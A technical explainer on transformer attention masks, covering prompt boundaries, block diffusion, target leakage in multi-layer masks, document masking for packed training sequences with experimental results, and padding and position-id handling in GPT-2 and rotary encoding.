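A related problem occurs when a user's prompt ends partway through a token. After the prompt "token", a model may give too little probability to a continuation with "s", because its training text normally contained "tokens" as a single piece. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) calls this the prompt boundary problem. One common remedy, token healing, removes the last token or tokens of the prompt and regenerates them, allowing only tokens that match the text the user typed. The paper also defines the desired probability of a continuation exactly, as the probability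 that the generated text begins with the prompt followed by the continuation, divided by the probability that it begins with the prompt.

Later characters can influence earlier tokens only over a limited distance. *Formalizing BPE Tokenization* (2023) proves that a program can tokenize from left to right by looking ahead a fixed distance, whatever the length of the text. A sufficient distance is the number of merge rules times the length of the longest string that a rule produces. With 50,000 rules and a longest string of 20 characters, that is a million characters, which is a poor estimate of the actual limit. When a model generates the text itself, later characters cannot change earlier tokens, provided the program keeps the generated tokens instead of tokenizing the text again.

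### Other patterns and whom they shield

Most other masks in common use relax the causal rule in some places and tighten it in others. The table gives the main patterns.

| Pattern | What a position may read | What cannot have influence |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Itself and everything before it | Later tokens on earlier outputs |
| Prefix | Inside the prefix, the whole prefix; after it, everything up to itself | The continuation on the prefix; later tokens of the continuation on earlier ones |
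| Encoder-decoder | In the source, the whole source; in the output text, the source and the output so far | The output text on the source; later output tokens on earlier ones |
| Two-stream | The tokens before it in a chosen order, and in one stream also its own token | A token, or any token after it in that order, on the prediction of that token |
| Block diffusion | Its own block and the finished blocks before it | The hidden tokens of a block, or any later block, on the predictions for that block |
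| Branches | The shared text and the earlier tokens of its own branch | One branch on another; any branch on the shared text |
| Tabular | For a test row, itself and the labeled rows; for a labeled row, the labeled rows | One test row on another; test rows on labeled rows |

All of these patterns are transitive, so the last column holds at any depth.

With a prefix mask, all the tokens of a prompt can influence one another, as in a model built to understand text rather than generate it. The model can't learn to predict prompt tokens, because each prompt position can already attend to the tokens that follow. If a program extends the bidirectional part of the prompt, it also has to recompute the cache for all of that part. The encoder-decoder pattern of the original transformer, which Vaswani and colleagues built for translation, provides a similar separation but uses different weights for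 the source and output text.

Some models for tables take labeled rows and unlabeled test rows as one input and predict the missing labels. If the mask stops test rows from attending to one another and labeled rows from attending to test rows, the prediction for each test row does not depend on the others. For example, if each row is a customer, a customer gets the same prediction whether scored alone or with a thousand others. The restriction on labeled rows is necessary because information would otherwise pass through them from one test row to another.

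### XLNet's two streams

A causal model predicts token $i+1$ at the position that holds token $i$, so it never has to predict a token from a vector that contains it. XLNet, a language model from 2019, learns to predict the tokens of a text in many different orders, so this shift no longer works. If the order is 3, 1, 4, 2, the model must predict token 4 without seeing it, but should be able to use token 4 when it predicts token 2. One vector at position 4 cannot be used for both predictions, because the residual connection would carry token 4 into its own prediction.

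XLNet therefore keeps two vectors at each position. The content vector at position 4 starts from token 4 and reads the content vectors at positions 3, 1 and 4. The query vector starts from the position number and a learned vector that contains no token, and it reads the content vectors at positions 3 and 1. The model predicts from the query vector, which no content vector reads. Li and Guo point out that an ordinary mask can express this whole arrangement if the two streams are placed end to end in a longer sequence.

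The order has to be the same in every layer. If some layer placed token 4 before token 1, the content vector at position 1 could pick up information about token 4 and pass it to the query vector at position 4 in a later layer.

### Block diffusion masks

Block diffusion models generate text one block at a time, from left to right, but fill in the blanks within a block in parallel. Each position attends to its whole block and all earlier blocks. With a block size of 1, this is the causal mask, as *BitLM* (2026) notes. With larger blocks, prefix invariance holds only at the ends of blocks, because a token can influence the positions before it in its own block. A program can therefore cache a block only once it is complete, which *Set Diffusion* (2026) lists among the drawbacks of this design. *DiCALM* (2026) uses bidirectional attention only in the block the model is filling in and causal attention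 in the text before it, so the finished text has prefix invariance at every token.

Training is harder to arrange, because each block has to appear in two forms. The model needs a noisy copy, with some tokens replaced by blanks, in order to practice filling them in. It also needs a clean copy as context for later blocks. Arriola and colleagues put both copies of the text into one long sequence and process them in a single pass. Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLaDA2.0*, write out the mask for their own models of this type. If $b(i)$ is the number of the block to which position $i$ belongs, and $B_{ij} = 1$ means that $i$ may read $j$, then within one document

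$$B_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } i \text{ and } j \text{ are noisy and } b(i) = b(j) \\ 1 & \text{if } i \text{ is noisy, } j \text{ is clean and } b(i) > b(j) \\ 1 & \text{if } i \text{ and } j \text{ are clean and } b(i) \ge b(j) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The strict inequality in the second line keeps a noisy block from reading its own clean copy, which contains the answers. The third line is just as important because it keeps clean blocks from reading later clean blocks. Otherwise, the clean copy of block 1 would take in information from clean block 2 in the first layer, and the noisy copy of block 2, which reads clean block 1, would receive its own answers in the second layer.

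*Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes a version that splits this work between two networks. An encoder reads the clean text block by block, and a decoder reads one noisy block and the encoder's output for strictly earlier blocks.

An experiment by Arriola and colleagues gives some evidence that such a mask works. With blocks of one token, block diffusion should predict text as well as an ordinary causal model, and no better. Their causal model had a perplexity of 22.88, where lower is better. The diffusion model's perplexity was at first higher, at most 25.56, which they traced to noisier training. When they replaced every token in the noisy copy with a blank, the diffusion model also reached 22.88. If the mask had let the model use the tokens it was predicting, its perplexity would probably have been far lower.

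LLaDA2.0 starts from causal models, which it treats as block diffusion with a block size of 1, and raises the block size in steps to 4,096, the full sequence length. At that size, the attention mask no longer stops any part of a document from influencing any other. The hidden tokens have no influence only because the program replaces them with blanks before the network runs. LLaDA2.0 later reduces the block size, for example to 32, so that caching works.

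### Checking several continuations at once

Suppose a program has to test three possible continuations of "The cat sat": "on the", "on a" and "under the". It can append the tokens "on", "the", "a", "under" and "the" and process them in one pass. An ordinary causal mask would give wrong results, because "a" would attend to the "the" before it, which belongs to a different continuation. A branch mask lets each added token attend only to the original text, itself and the earlier tokens of its own branch. The first "the" and "a" also get the same position number, because each would be the fifth word of its sentence. The model's output on each branch is then the same as in a separate run.

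*LEAP* uses an extreme form of this in a diffusion model, where every candidate word is its own branch. The paper proves that the outputs at the original positions are identical to those from a run without the candidates. The program can therefore take its ordinary predictions from the same pass and cache the original text without any temporary tokens.

### A mask that hides the target in only one layer

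A bidirectional model could learn from every token in a text at once if each position could use every token except the one it has to predict. Blocking position $i$ from attending only to position $i+1$ doesn't guarantee this in a model with more than one layer, because information about the blocked token can pass through another position. For example, position 1 predicts token 2, so it can't attend to position 2. But position 3 predicts token 4, so it can attend to position 2 in the first layer. Position 1 can then attend to position 3 in the second layer and receive information about token 2.

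A small calculation shows how completely the token can leak. Let each vector be a single number, and let every position give equal weight to all the positions it may read. There are three tokens, with starting numbers 0, $t$ and 0. In the first layer, position 1 reads positions 1 and 3 and stays at 0. Position 3 reads all three, and their average is $t/3$, which the residual connection adds to its own 0. In the second layer, position 1 again reads positions 1 and 3, whose average is now

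$$\frac{0 + t/3}{2} = \frac{t}{6}$$

The network can multiply the result by six to recover the hidden token exactly.

Adding more tokens makes this worse. Only position $i$ is barred from reading token $i+1$, so every position other than $i$ and $i+1$ can relay information about that token to position $i$. In a text of 500 tokens, that gives 498 possible relays for each blocked pair. For any text of at least three tokens, two layers are enough for every token to influence every position, so this mask guarantees nothing in a network with more than one layer.

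### The mask in *Regret Pre-training*

*Regret Pre-training* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) defines exactly this mask. The method runs the same model twice at each training step, once as a student with an ordinary causal mask and once as a teacher that can also see later tokens. An additional loss pulls the student's predictions toward the teacher's. In the GlobalRegret version, the teacher at position $i$ can read everything in the document except position $i+1$, which holds the target.

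The paper describes the teacher's context as the whole text without the target. That is correct for a single layer, but the model in the experiments has 16. As the equations are written, the target can indirectly influence the teacher's prediction from the second layer on. The paper does not mention this indirect path, so the leak appears to be unintended.

The other version, LocalRegret, lets the teacher attend to one position ahead. That position holds the target, so the paper's own definition puts the answer in the teacher's context. Each layer extends this reach by one position, so after 16 layers the teacher's output can depend on 16 future tokens, although the paper describes the context as exactly one.

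The leak does not invalidate the student's test results, because the student's own mask is causal. Zhao and colleagues report an average accuracy of 33.9% with GlobalRegret, compared with 30.2% for ordinary training, but the leak makes the cause of this improvement less clear. If the teacher copied the target with full confidence, the additional loss would be $-\log P_S(x_{i+1})$, where $P_S$ is the student's probability. This would repeat the ordinary training loss and add no information about the wider context. However, the method never adjusts the weights through the teacher run, so nothing directly trains the teacher to copy, and the accuracy figures don't show whether it does.

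### Two masks that keep the target hidden

Butterfly Attention, a design by Li and Guo, has the same goal as GlobalRegret but blocks the indirect paths. The input contains two copies of the text and a set of prediction positions. Each token in the forward copy attends only to itself and earlier tokens in that copy, while the backward copy allows only itself and later tokens. The position that predicts token $k$ attends to the tokens before $k$ in the forward copy and the tokens after $k$ in the backward copy. None of those vectors can contain information about token $k$, because the masks within each copy prevent them from attending to it.

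The prediction position also needs a starting vector that excludes token $k$, or the residual connection would pass that token to the output. Li and Guo use the average of the two neighboring tokens. In their final formula, the position attends to the backward copy only from token $k+2$ on, so it gets token $k+1$ from this average. One line of their derivation instead connects the prediction to the backward copy of token $k$, which would leak the answer. This looks like an indexing error, and implementations should follow the final formula.

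The separation lengthens a text of $n$ tokens to $3n-2$ positions, or 2,998 for 1,000 tokens. It also means that only the prediction positions, not the tokens in either copy, can combine context from both sides. Li and Guo prove that the design isolates the target but leave testing it in a trained model to future work.

*LEAP* can keep full bidirectional attention among its original tokens because they contain a blank in place of the answer the model has to fill in. Possible answers appear only as added candidates, and the extra copy of a blank never attends to the candidates for that blank. The paper calls this self-blinding.

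Copies must not attend to one another, and neither must candidates, because information about a blank's candidate could then reach that blank's copy through a later layer. Suppose blank A has the candidate "red" and blank B has the candidate "car". The copy of B may attend to "red", since that is a candidate for a different blank. If the copy of A could then attend to the copy of B, information about "red" would reach the copy of A in the second layer, so *LEAP* blocks that connection.

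The added tokens add much less overhead than in Butterfly Attention. *LEAP* keeps only candidates with a probability of at least 0.2, so a blank can have at most five candidates. In tests on one set of mathematics problems and one set of programming problems, the sequence grew by at most 3.6% and each step took at most 9% longer.

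## How are documents packed into one training sequence kept apart, and does it improve the model?

A training sequence often contains several unrelated documents. A document mask keeps them apart however many layers the network has, because the mask is transitive. Under the right conditions, each document also gets exactly the outputs it would get if the network processed it alone. Only experiments can show whether this improves the model.

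### Why developers pack documents

Krell, Perez and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Sequence Packing without Cross-contamination*, measured how much computation padding wastes in BERT, a bidirectional language model that learns by filling in hidden words. With sequences of up to 512 tokens, its Wikipedia training set contained 8.33 billion tokens, 4.17 billion of them padding. Packing several texts into each sequence removed nearly all the padding and made training about twice as fast.

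The usual way to pack is to join all the documents end to end, with a separator token after each, and cut the result into sequences of equal length. This needs no padding, but it cuts many documents in two. *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2024) instead cuts only documents too long for one sequence, then combines whole documents and pieces to nearly fill each sequence. On roughly a billion web documents, this method needed only 0.0024% more sequences of 2,048 tokens than joining and cutting did.

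If a document is split across two training sequences, no attention mask, including a document mask, can let tokens in the second part attend to the first.

### The mask for two documents

Suppose a sequence contains the documents "Birds sing" and "Snow fell overnight", and each word is one token. An ordinary causal mask lets "Snow" read "Birds" and "sing". Write $d(i)$ for the number of the document at position $i$. For a left-to-right model, the document mask adds a second condition to the causal one:

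$$B_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } d(i) = d(j) \text{ and } j \le i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0&0&0\\ 1&1&0&0&0\\ 0&0&1&0&0\\ 0&0&1&1&0\\ 0&0&1&1&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The ones in the mask form a separate triangle for each document along the diagonal, so this pattern is called a block-diagonal causal mask. In a bidirectional model such as BERT, the triangles become full squares.

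Suppose the values at the five positions are 10, 20, 3, 9 and 6, and each position gives equal weight to every position it can attend to. The table shows the attention output at the last word, "overnight".

| Values in the first document | Mask | Output at "overnight" |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 20 | causal | 9.6 |
| 100, 200 | causal | 63.6 |
| 10, 20 | document | 6 |
| 100, 200 | document | 6 |
| no first document | causal | 6 |

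A separator token does not provide this isolation, because it is an ordinary token that a model can at most learn to treat as a sign that the earlier text no longer matters. In *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training*, Zhao, Qu and colleagues (2024) found that replacing the separator with a line break raised perplexity by 13.5% to 15.3% in models trained without a document mask, which is evidence that those models had learned to rely on the separator.

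The same models still attended across it, however. In another test, Zhao and colleagues placed an unrelated document of 256 tokens before a second document. At the 256th token of the second document, the models still gave the unrelated one 45% to 52% of their attention, averaged over layers. Evenly spread attention would have given it about 50% at that point. These weights are far from zero, although attention weights are a poor measure of influence.

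### Why a packed document gets the same outputs as a separate one

The theorem about dependency sets applies to pairs of inputs of the same length. It implies that replacing "Birds sing" with two other words cannot affect the outputs for "Snow fell overnight". Removing the first document changes the sequence length, so that case needs a separate proof, also by induction.

Suppose a document of $m$ tokens begins just after position $a$ in a packed sequence. Its $t$-th token is then at position $a+t$ in the pack and at position $t$ when the document is alone. Write $h_\ell$ for the vector at a position after layer $\ell$. The claim is that

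$$h^{\text{pack}}_\ell(a+t) = h^{\text{alone}}_\ell(t) \quad \text{for every layer } \ell \text{ and every } t = 1, \dots, m.$$

Before the first layer, each vector depends only on the token and its position id. The tokens are the same in both runs, and the position ids are the same if numbering restarts with each document. For a two-token document followed by a three-token document, Krell and colleagues use the position ids 0, 1, 0, 1, 2.

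Now suppose the claim holds after layer $\ell$. Token $t$ attends to positions $a+1$ to $a+t$ in the pack, and to positions 1 to $t$ when its document is processed alone. These positions match one to one and hold the same vectors, so they produce the same queries, keys, values and scores. The attention formula therefore has the same terms in both runs. The remaining operations act on each position separately, so the claim also holds after layer $\ell+1$.

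The proof needs the same assumptions as the theorem. For example, it fails if a recurrent layer carries its state from one document into the next. If the assumptions hold, the result applies regardless of which documents share a sequence, how many there are, or their order.

BERT's mask has squares instead of triangles, but the proof is otherwise the same. Krell and colleagues also trained BERT from scratch on packed sequences and tested it on questions about short passages. The larger of their two models had an F1 score of 90.65, which measures the overlap between given and correct answers, and gave the exact answer in 84.12% of cases. The original BERT's figures were 90.9 and 84.1%. Even when the outputs are equal, the trained models can differ, because packing changes which texts contribute to the same training step.

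Some models don't need restarted position ids. Rotary position encoding, which many current language models use, rotates each query and key by angles proportional to its position number. The score then depends on position only through the difference between the two numbers. For tokens $t$ and $s$ of the same document, this difference is

$$(a+t) - (a+s) = t - s,$$

so the starting point $a$ cancels out. Ding and colleagues therefore left the position ids running through the whole sequence, and Zhao and colleagues did the same. The cancellation is exact in mathematics, although rounding can leave small differences in a real program. BERT adds a learned vector for each position number, so nothing cancels and the numbering has to restart.

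### What packed documents still share

All the documents in a sequence update the same weights. If $L_k(\theta)$ is the loss on document $k$ and $\eta$ is the size of the training step, a simple update is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta \sum_k \nabla L_k(\theta).$$

Each term in the sum depends on one document, but the new weights depend on all of them. After the update, "Birds sing" may affect the outputs for "Snow fell overnight", just as it could if they were in different sequences of the same batch. A document mask therefore cannot stop a confidential training document from affecting what the model writes later.

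The loss also needs adjusting at the boundaries between documents. In left-to-right training, the target at each position is normally the next token in the sequence, so the target at "sing" would be "Snow". The mask prevents "sing" from reading "Snow" but does not remove this target, so the model would be trained to predict the opening of an unrelated document. If a separator follows "sing", the separator gets this target instead. To match training on each document separately, the program has to leave this term out of the loss at each boundary.

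Packing can change how much each text counts when a task has one loss per text instead of one per token. Suppose one pack contains a single text with a loss of 3, and another contains three texts with a loss of 1 each. Averaging within each pack and then across packs gives 2, but the average over the four texts is 1.5. Krell and colleagues avoid this by calculating each text's loss separately before combining the losses.

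Packing also increases the number of texts in each update, which about doubled in the BERT experiments. Halving the number of sequences per update to compensate gave packed and unpacked training almost identical learning curves. When the number of sequences stayed the same, the model learned more slowly at first, and adjusting the training settings only partly made up for this. Such differences come from how training combines documents and can occur even when the mask works perfectly.

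### Computing the separation

A program can keep the documents separate in two ways. The simpler way is to build the full mask matrix, calculate a score for every pair of positions, and add $-\infty$ to the scores of pairs whose tokens belong to different documents. This works with almost any attention program, but much of the computation is spent on scores that the mask then discards.

The other way is to use a variable-length kernel. A kernel is a small program that runs on the accelerator chip, and this type receives a list of cumulative document lengths along with the tokens. For documents of two and three tokens, the list is 0, 2, 5, and the kernel treats positions 0 and 1 as one sequence and positions 2 to 4 as another. It never compares tokens from different documents, so no forbidden score or value enters the calculation.

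The savings grow with the number of documents. Ordinary causal attention over 8,192 tokens needs about 33.6 million scores per head in each layer. For eight documents of 1,024 tokens each, a variable-length kernel needs only about 4.2 million. However, the kernel keeps documents separate only if its list of boundaries is correct, so the separation fails if software loses the boundaries before they reach the kernel.

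Zhao and colleagues measured how much a document mask slows training on 128 GPUs. With FlashAttention-2, a fast attention program that supports documents of different lengths, training was 4% slower than with an ordinary causal mask. This would add less than two hours to an ordinary run, which took 40 hours. Efficiency fell much more with two methods that used a full mask matrix, by 32% with xFormers, a library of transformer components, and by 52% with a standard implementation in PyTorch, a neural network framework. Both figures are relative to ordinary causal training with FlashAttention-2, so part of the loss may come from slower attention code rather than the mask.

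Ding and colleagues noticed no slowdown from document masking with FlashAttention-2. A full mask can also have little effect on speed when sequences are short. When Krell and colleagues used one for BERT's 512-token sequences on Graphcore chips, the mask and the separate losses together reduced speed by about 4.3%.

An advantage of computing the full matrix is that every sequence takes the same time. A variable-length kernel computes about eight times as many scores for one document of 8,192 tokens as for eight documents of 1,024. When many chips train a model together, the faster ones have to wait for the slowest. Krell and colleagues raise this objection to kernels that save time by skipping padding, and it also applies when packed documents differ greatly in length.

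### Evidence from bidirectional models

Whether separation improves the model depends on what the model would otherwise learn from the neighboring documents. They might only add noise or teach the model something useful, such as how to ignore irrelevant text.

Bidirectional models have the most to lose from mixing documents, because later documents can affect earlier ones too.

Krell and colleagues tested this by continuing to train a partly trained BERT on packed sequences. Without their adjustments for packing, accuracy at filling in hidden words fell sharply, and longer training did not restore it. With the mask but without restarted position ids, accuracy stopped improving at 71.8%, just short of the 72.1% target. The paper elsewhere gives the target as 71.2%, which this model would have passed. With either target, the mask clearly mattered much more than the restarted position ids in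 this test.

The drop may be large partly because the model had previously trained on separate texts and the change was sudden. Krell and colleagues also cite RoBERTa, a later version of BERT, where combining text from different documents with only a separator between them lowered scores on later tasks by an average of just 0.35%.

LLaDA2.0, a family of diffusion language models with up to 100 billion parameters, uses a document mask throughout its main training. Bie and colleagues report that the mask consistently gave better results than two other training techniques they tried, and they call it "more fundamental". They give no figures for this comparison, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

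### Evidence from left-to-right models

The most detailed comparison is by Zhao and colleagues. They trained four models with 1.3 billion parameters on the same 150 billion tokens, changing only how they packed and masked the documents. Three models used an ordinary causal mask over the whole sequence. One of these had documents packed at random, one had documents packed with others from the same source (such as Wikipedia or GitHub), and one had documents on related subjects packed together using a search method. The fourth model had a document mask. They trained all four with sequences of 2,048 tokens and again with 8,192.

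The first number in each table cell is for the shorter sequences and the second is for the longer ones. Classification is the average accuracy on seven tasks where the prompt contains worked examples. Recall is the percentage of factual questions that the model answered correctly without a source text.

| Packing and mask | Perplexity (lower is better) | Classification | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
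| Random, causal mask | 9.17 / 9.07 | 63.54 / 62.43 | 10.33 / 7.99 |
| Same source, causal mask | 8.83 / 8.85 | 65.02 / 65.96 | 11.12 / 7.92 |
| Related documents, causal mask | 8.55 / 8.29 | 70.91 / 69.47 | 11.34 / 8.23 |
| Document mask | 8.41 / 8.08 | 70.52 / 71.23 | 11.60 / 10.99 |

The document mask improved every average in the table compared with random packing under a causal mask. It reduced perplexity more with longer sequences. The average document in this collection had about 1,100 tokens, so a sequence of 8,192 tokens mixes roughly seven or eight documents, while one of 2,048 tokens mixes about two. The greatest improvement was on code, where perplexity fell from 7.50 to 5.01 with 8,192-token sequences.

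The perplexity test favors the mask in one respect, because it presents each document alone, as masked training does. It is still reasonable, since a user's prompt does not normally follow an unrelated document. The model trained on isolated documents also did better than the model with random packing on the classification prompts, which are a harder test because they contain up to 48 separate examples.

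Ding and colleagues tested the mask on a much larger model, with 13 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens. They first compared training with and without the mask on documents joined and cut in the usual way into sequences of 2,048 tokens. They then combined the mask with their own packing method, which cuts fewer documents. Higher scores are better in every row except perplexity.

| Measure | Joined and cut, no document mask | Joined and cut, document mask | Fewer cuts, document mask |
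|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 9.64 | 9.53 | 9.53 |
| Reading comprehension | 46.71 | 47.92 | 48.92 |
| Inference between sentences | 49.26 | 50.35 | 52.31 |
| Following the given context | 40.60 | 42.41 | 46.30 |
| Summarization | 12.16 | 11.79 | 13.14 |
| Common sense and general knowledge | 64.38 | 64.77 | 64.84 |

The mask alone slightly improved most of the task averages but made summarization worse. Reducing the number of cuts did not improve perplexity further, but it raised all five task averages, most of them by more than the mask had. For summarization in particular, keeping a document whole seems to matter more than keeping it separate from its neighbors.

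*KORMo* (2025), a report on an open Korean and English model, compares masks in a small trial model with 1.33 billion parameters, trained on 60 billion tokens of English web text. The document mask raised the average of nine test scores from 43.38% to 44.48%, and each of the nine improved. When the model also had a sliding window of 1,024 tokens, the document mask raised the average less, from 43.33% to 43.59%. The developers chose the document mask without a window for their full model of 10.8 billion parameters.

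In these studies, the mask tends to help, but the size of the improvement varies. At a sequence length of 2,048, perplexity fell by about 8% in the 1.3-billion-parameter model of Zhao and colleagues and by only about 1% in the 13-billion-parameter model of Ding and colleagues. In a 0.3-billion-parameter model that Zhao and colleagues trained on 13 billion tokens, perplexity fell by about 20%, from 15.47 to 12.44.

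Larger models with more training may learn to ignore unrelated text without a mask, so adding one helps less. However, the two groups used different training texts, so model size may not explain the difference. The studies also appear to have trained only one model for each setting, so small differences, such as the drop in summarization, could be due to chance. The results for small models are therefore weak evidence of how much masking would benefit today's largest ones.

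### The case for letting documents read each other

OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 large language model, on packed documents without a document mask. According to Zhao and colleagues, it did so for efficiency, and several widely used training programs did the same. Efficiency was a stronger reason when separating documents required a full mask matrix. Masking now slows training by 4% or less, so speed alone is no longer a strong reason to leave documents unmasked.

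Seeing several documents together during training might also teach a model to handle real prompts, which often combine several texts. Earlier researchers suggested that both related documents and deliberate distractions could teach this skill. The results for random packing do not suggest that any mixture helps, but those for related documents are more favorable. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, the model trained on related documents without a document mask did better than the masked model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages. It scored 10.30 against 8.29 with the shorter sequences and 14.46 against 12.60 with the longer ones.

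The masked model scored higher on most of the other reading tasks. For the longer sequences, the paper reports an overall average of 34.54 for related documents and 33.18 for the masked model. But the six individual scores for related documents average 32.71, so the masked model did slightly better overall.

A developer cannot combine the benefits of packing related documents and applying a document mask, because the mask prevents the documents from giving each other context. Each document gets the outputs it would get alone, so the choice of neighbors can only change which documents contribute to the same training step.

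Trillion Labs' *Trillion 7B Technical Report* (2025) describes a model deliberately trained with attention between packed documents. The company wanted the model to work well in Korean, which has far less available text than English. Only about a tenth of the two trillion training tokens were in languages other than English. The packing method puts documents in at least two languages into the same sequence, and the mask lets tokens attend across the language boundary. Trillion Labs expected this to help the model apply what it learned from English text to Korean, much as text that switches between languages can.

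If a mask allows reading between some documents, it may also let influence pass between documents it is meant to separate. Suppose a sequence contains an English document, then a Korean one, then another English one, and the mask blocks reading only between documents in the same language. This mask is not transitive, so the first English document can still influence the second through the Korean one.

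When the finished model answered a question correctly in English, it also answered the Korean version correctly in 77.5% of cases. The figure was 77.4% for Qwen 2.5, which had trained on more than eight times as many tokens, and 67.7% for Llama 3.1. But the models also differ in their training texts and tokenizers. Trillion Labs reports no comparison in which only the mask changes, so the mask's effect on transfer between languages is unclear. The experiment in *KORMo* can't measure that effect either, because it used only English training text.

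## How can padding and position numbers let excluded tokens affect the result?

A masked token still takes up a place in the sequence. If the program counts that place when it numbers the other tokens, the masked token changes their position ids and therefore their input vectors. The outputs at those tokens then change, even though the masked token gets an attention weight of exactly zero. The theorem about dependency sets rules this out by assuming that each position has a fixed number.

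Usually only the number of masked tokens matters, not their content, so this is shape influence. It can still affect users. When a server batches a short prompt with a longer one, it pads the short prompt to the same length, so the amount of padding depends on the length of someone else's prompt.

### Left padding and right padding

A padding mask prevents real tokens from attending to padding tokens, but the padding positions still have their own queries, and the network computes outputs for them. Dramko and colleagues point out that these outputs may be nonsense but cannot affect a real token.

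With right padding, the real tokens come first and the padding follows. Numbering from the start of the row gives the real tokens the right position ids, and a causal mask stops them from attending to anything later. By prefix invariance, their vectors are the same as without padding, even if the program has no padding mask. A bidirectional model such as BERT has no causal mask, so it needs the padding mask.

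Right padding is awkward when a model generates text for a batch of prompts. The program takes its prediction from the last column and adds the new token after it, but for a short prompt that column contains filler. Left padding puts the ends of all the prompts in the same column. The filler then comes before the real tokens, and a causal mask lets those tokens attend to it, so a padding mask becomes necessary. With both masks applied, the first padding positions have no key to attend to, which causes other problems. Left padding also requires correcting the position ids.

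### Three padding tokens in GPT-2

GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, learns a separate vector for each of 1,024 position numbers and adds it to the token's vector. Hugging Face's *GPT-2*, a documentation page for its Transformers library, describes position ids as indices into this set of vectors and the attention mask only as a way to avoid attention to padding. Masking the padding therefore does not by itself renumber the real tokens.

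Suppose three padding tokens come before "Snow fell overnight", and each word is one token. The padding mask has a 1 for each real token and a 0 for each padding token.

| | pad | pad | pad | Snow | fell | overnight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding mask | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Position ids if every place counts | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Running total of the mask | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
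| Corrected position ids | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

If every place counts, "Snow" gets the vector for position 3, as if it were the fourth word of a text whose first three words the model cannot see. The correction subtracts 1 from the running total and replaces negative results with 0. If $m_k$ is the mask value at place $k$, the position id at place $i$ is

$$p_i = \max\left(0,\ \sum_{k=1}^{i} m_k - 1\right)$$

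The padding tokens also get position id 0, which doesn't affect the result because no real token attends to them. The next generated token adds another 1 to the mask and gets position id 3, as it would without padding.

Masked padding can still ruin the output if it shifts the position ids of the real words. In the forum thread *Padding to the left of the inputs, GPT2LMHeadModel gives different answer*, the user wangkuiyi gave GPT-2 the text "Hello, my dog is cute", and it continued with a sentence about a puppy. With four masked tokens added on the left, it repeated the word "hello" instead. The reply pointed to the position ids, which should stay the same for a given word however much padding comes before it.

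*Batch generation with GPT2*, another thread on Hugging Face's forum, describes how the library corrects the problem. The text-generation function computes position ids from the padding mask, so the caller has to supply that mask. According to the thread, training does not use this function, and the GPT-2 code itself numbered every position, including padding. Its advice is to pad on the right for training and on the left for generation, or to supply the position ids explicitly.

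The formula also works when the cache already holds some tokens. One participant in the thread asked about two cached tokens followed by two padding tokens and three new ones. The mask for all seven is 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, which gives position ids 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4. The new tokens correctly continue the numbering from the cached ones. If the mask left out the cached tokens, the numbering would restart at 0.

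### Outputs that the program has to discard

The outputs at padding positions must not enter the loss or any average over the text. Suppose three predictions of real tokens have losses of 2, 1 and 3, and two predictions at padding positions have losses of 9 each. The correct average is 2, but including the padding gives 4.8. If the program sets the two padding losses to zero but still divides by five, the average is 1.2 and still changes with the amount of padding. The program has to divide by the number of real predictions. The same correction applies to an average of the output vectors.

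With right padding, the last real token also has a filler token as its target, and the program has to skip that target too. In the Transformers library, a label of −100 excludes a target from the loss. GPT-2 has no padding token, so developers often use its end-of-text token as filler. If the program then skips every target with that token, it also skips the real end-of-text token, and the model gets no training in when to stop.

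Packing avoids most of this filler, but it can make the mask depend on the position ids. *Enhancing Training Efficiency Using Packing with Flash Attention* (Kundu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature of the Transformers library that uses position ids to mark where one training example ends and the next begins. For four examples of 4, 8, 5 and 11 tokens, the ids run from 0 to 3, 0 to 7, 0 to 4 and 0 to 10. The library calculates the example lengths from these restarts and passes them to a variable-length kernel. If the ids ran from 0 to 27 instead, the library would treat all 28 tokens as one example, and tokens from later examples could attend to earlier ones.

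With the correct position numbers, packing and padding should train nearly the same model. Kundu and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 language model on about 20,000 short examples. The loss on held-out text was 1.266 with padding and 1.262 when the same small batches were packed. Packing also raised throughput from 771 to 1,455 tokens per second.

### Why a shift cancels in rotary encoding

In exact arithmetic, masked padding on the left doesn't change the result in a model with rotary encoding, even if the program counts the padding when numbering the tokens. The padding shifts every real token's position by the same amount, and this shift cancels when attention compares two positions, just as it does for packed documents whose position numbers continue from one document to the next.

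Rotary encoding splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. At position $i$, it turns the arrow by an angle of $i\theta$, where the frequency $\theta$ differs from pair to pair. Consider one pair, and let the query arrow have length $|q|$ and angle $\phi_q$ before turning, and the key arrow length $|k|$ and angle $\phi_k$. The dot product of two arrows is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them:

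$$|q||k| \cos\big((\phi_q + i\theta) - (\phi_k + j\theta)\big) = |q||k| \cos\big(\phi_q - \phi_k + (i-j)\theta\big)$$

The attention score is the sum of these terms over all the pairs, divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$. Adding the same number to $i$ and $j$ leaves $i-j$ unchanged, so every term stays the same. Rotary encoding does not rotate the values, so the layer's output also stays the same. The same is true of each later layer, so the outputs for "Snow fell overnight" are the same whether the numbering starts at 0 or at 3.

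Let the query and key arrows both start as $(1, 0)$, and let $\theta$ be 30 degrees. At position 3, the query turns by 90 degrees to $(0, 1)$. At position 1, the key turns by 30 degrees to about $(0.866, 0.5)$, and the dot product is 0.5. If both move four positions along, they turn to about $(-0.866, -0.5)$ and $(-0.866, 0.5)$, and the dot product is still $0.75 - 0.25 = 0.5$. The shift cancels in exact arithmetic, but rounding breaks the cancellation.

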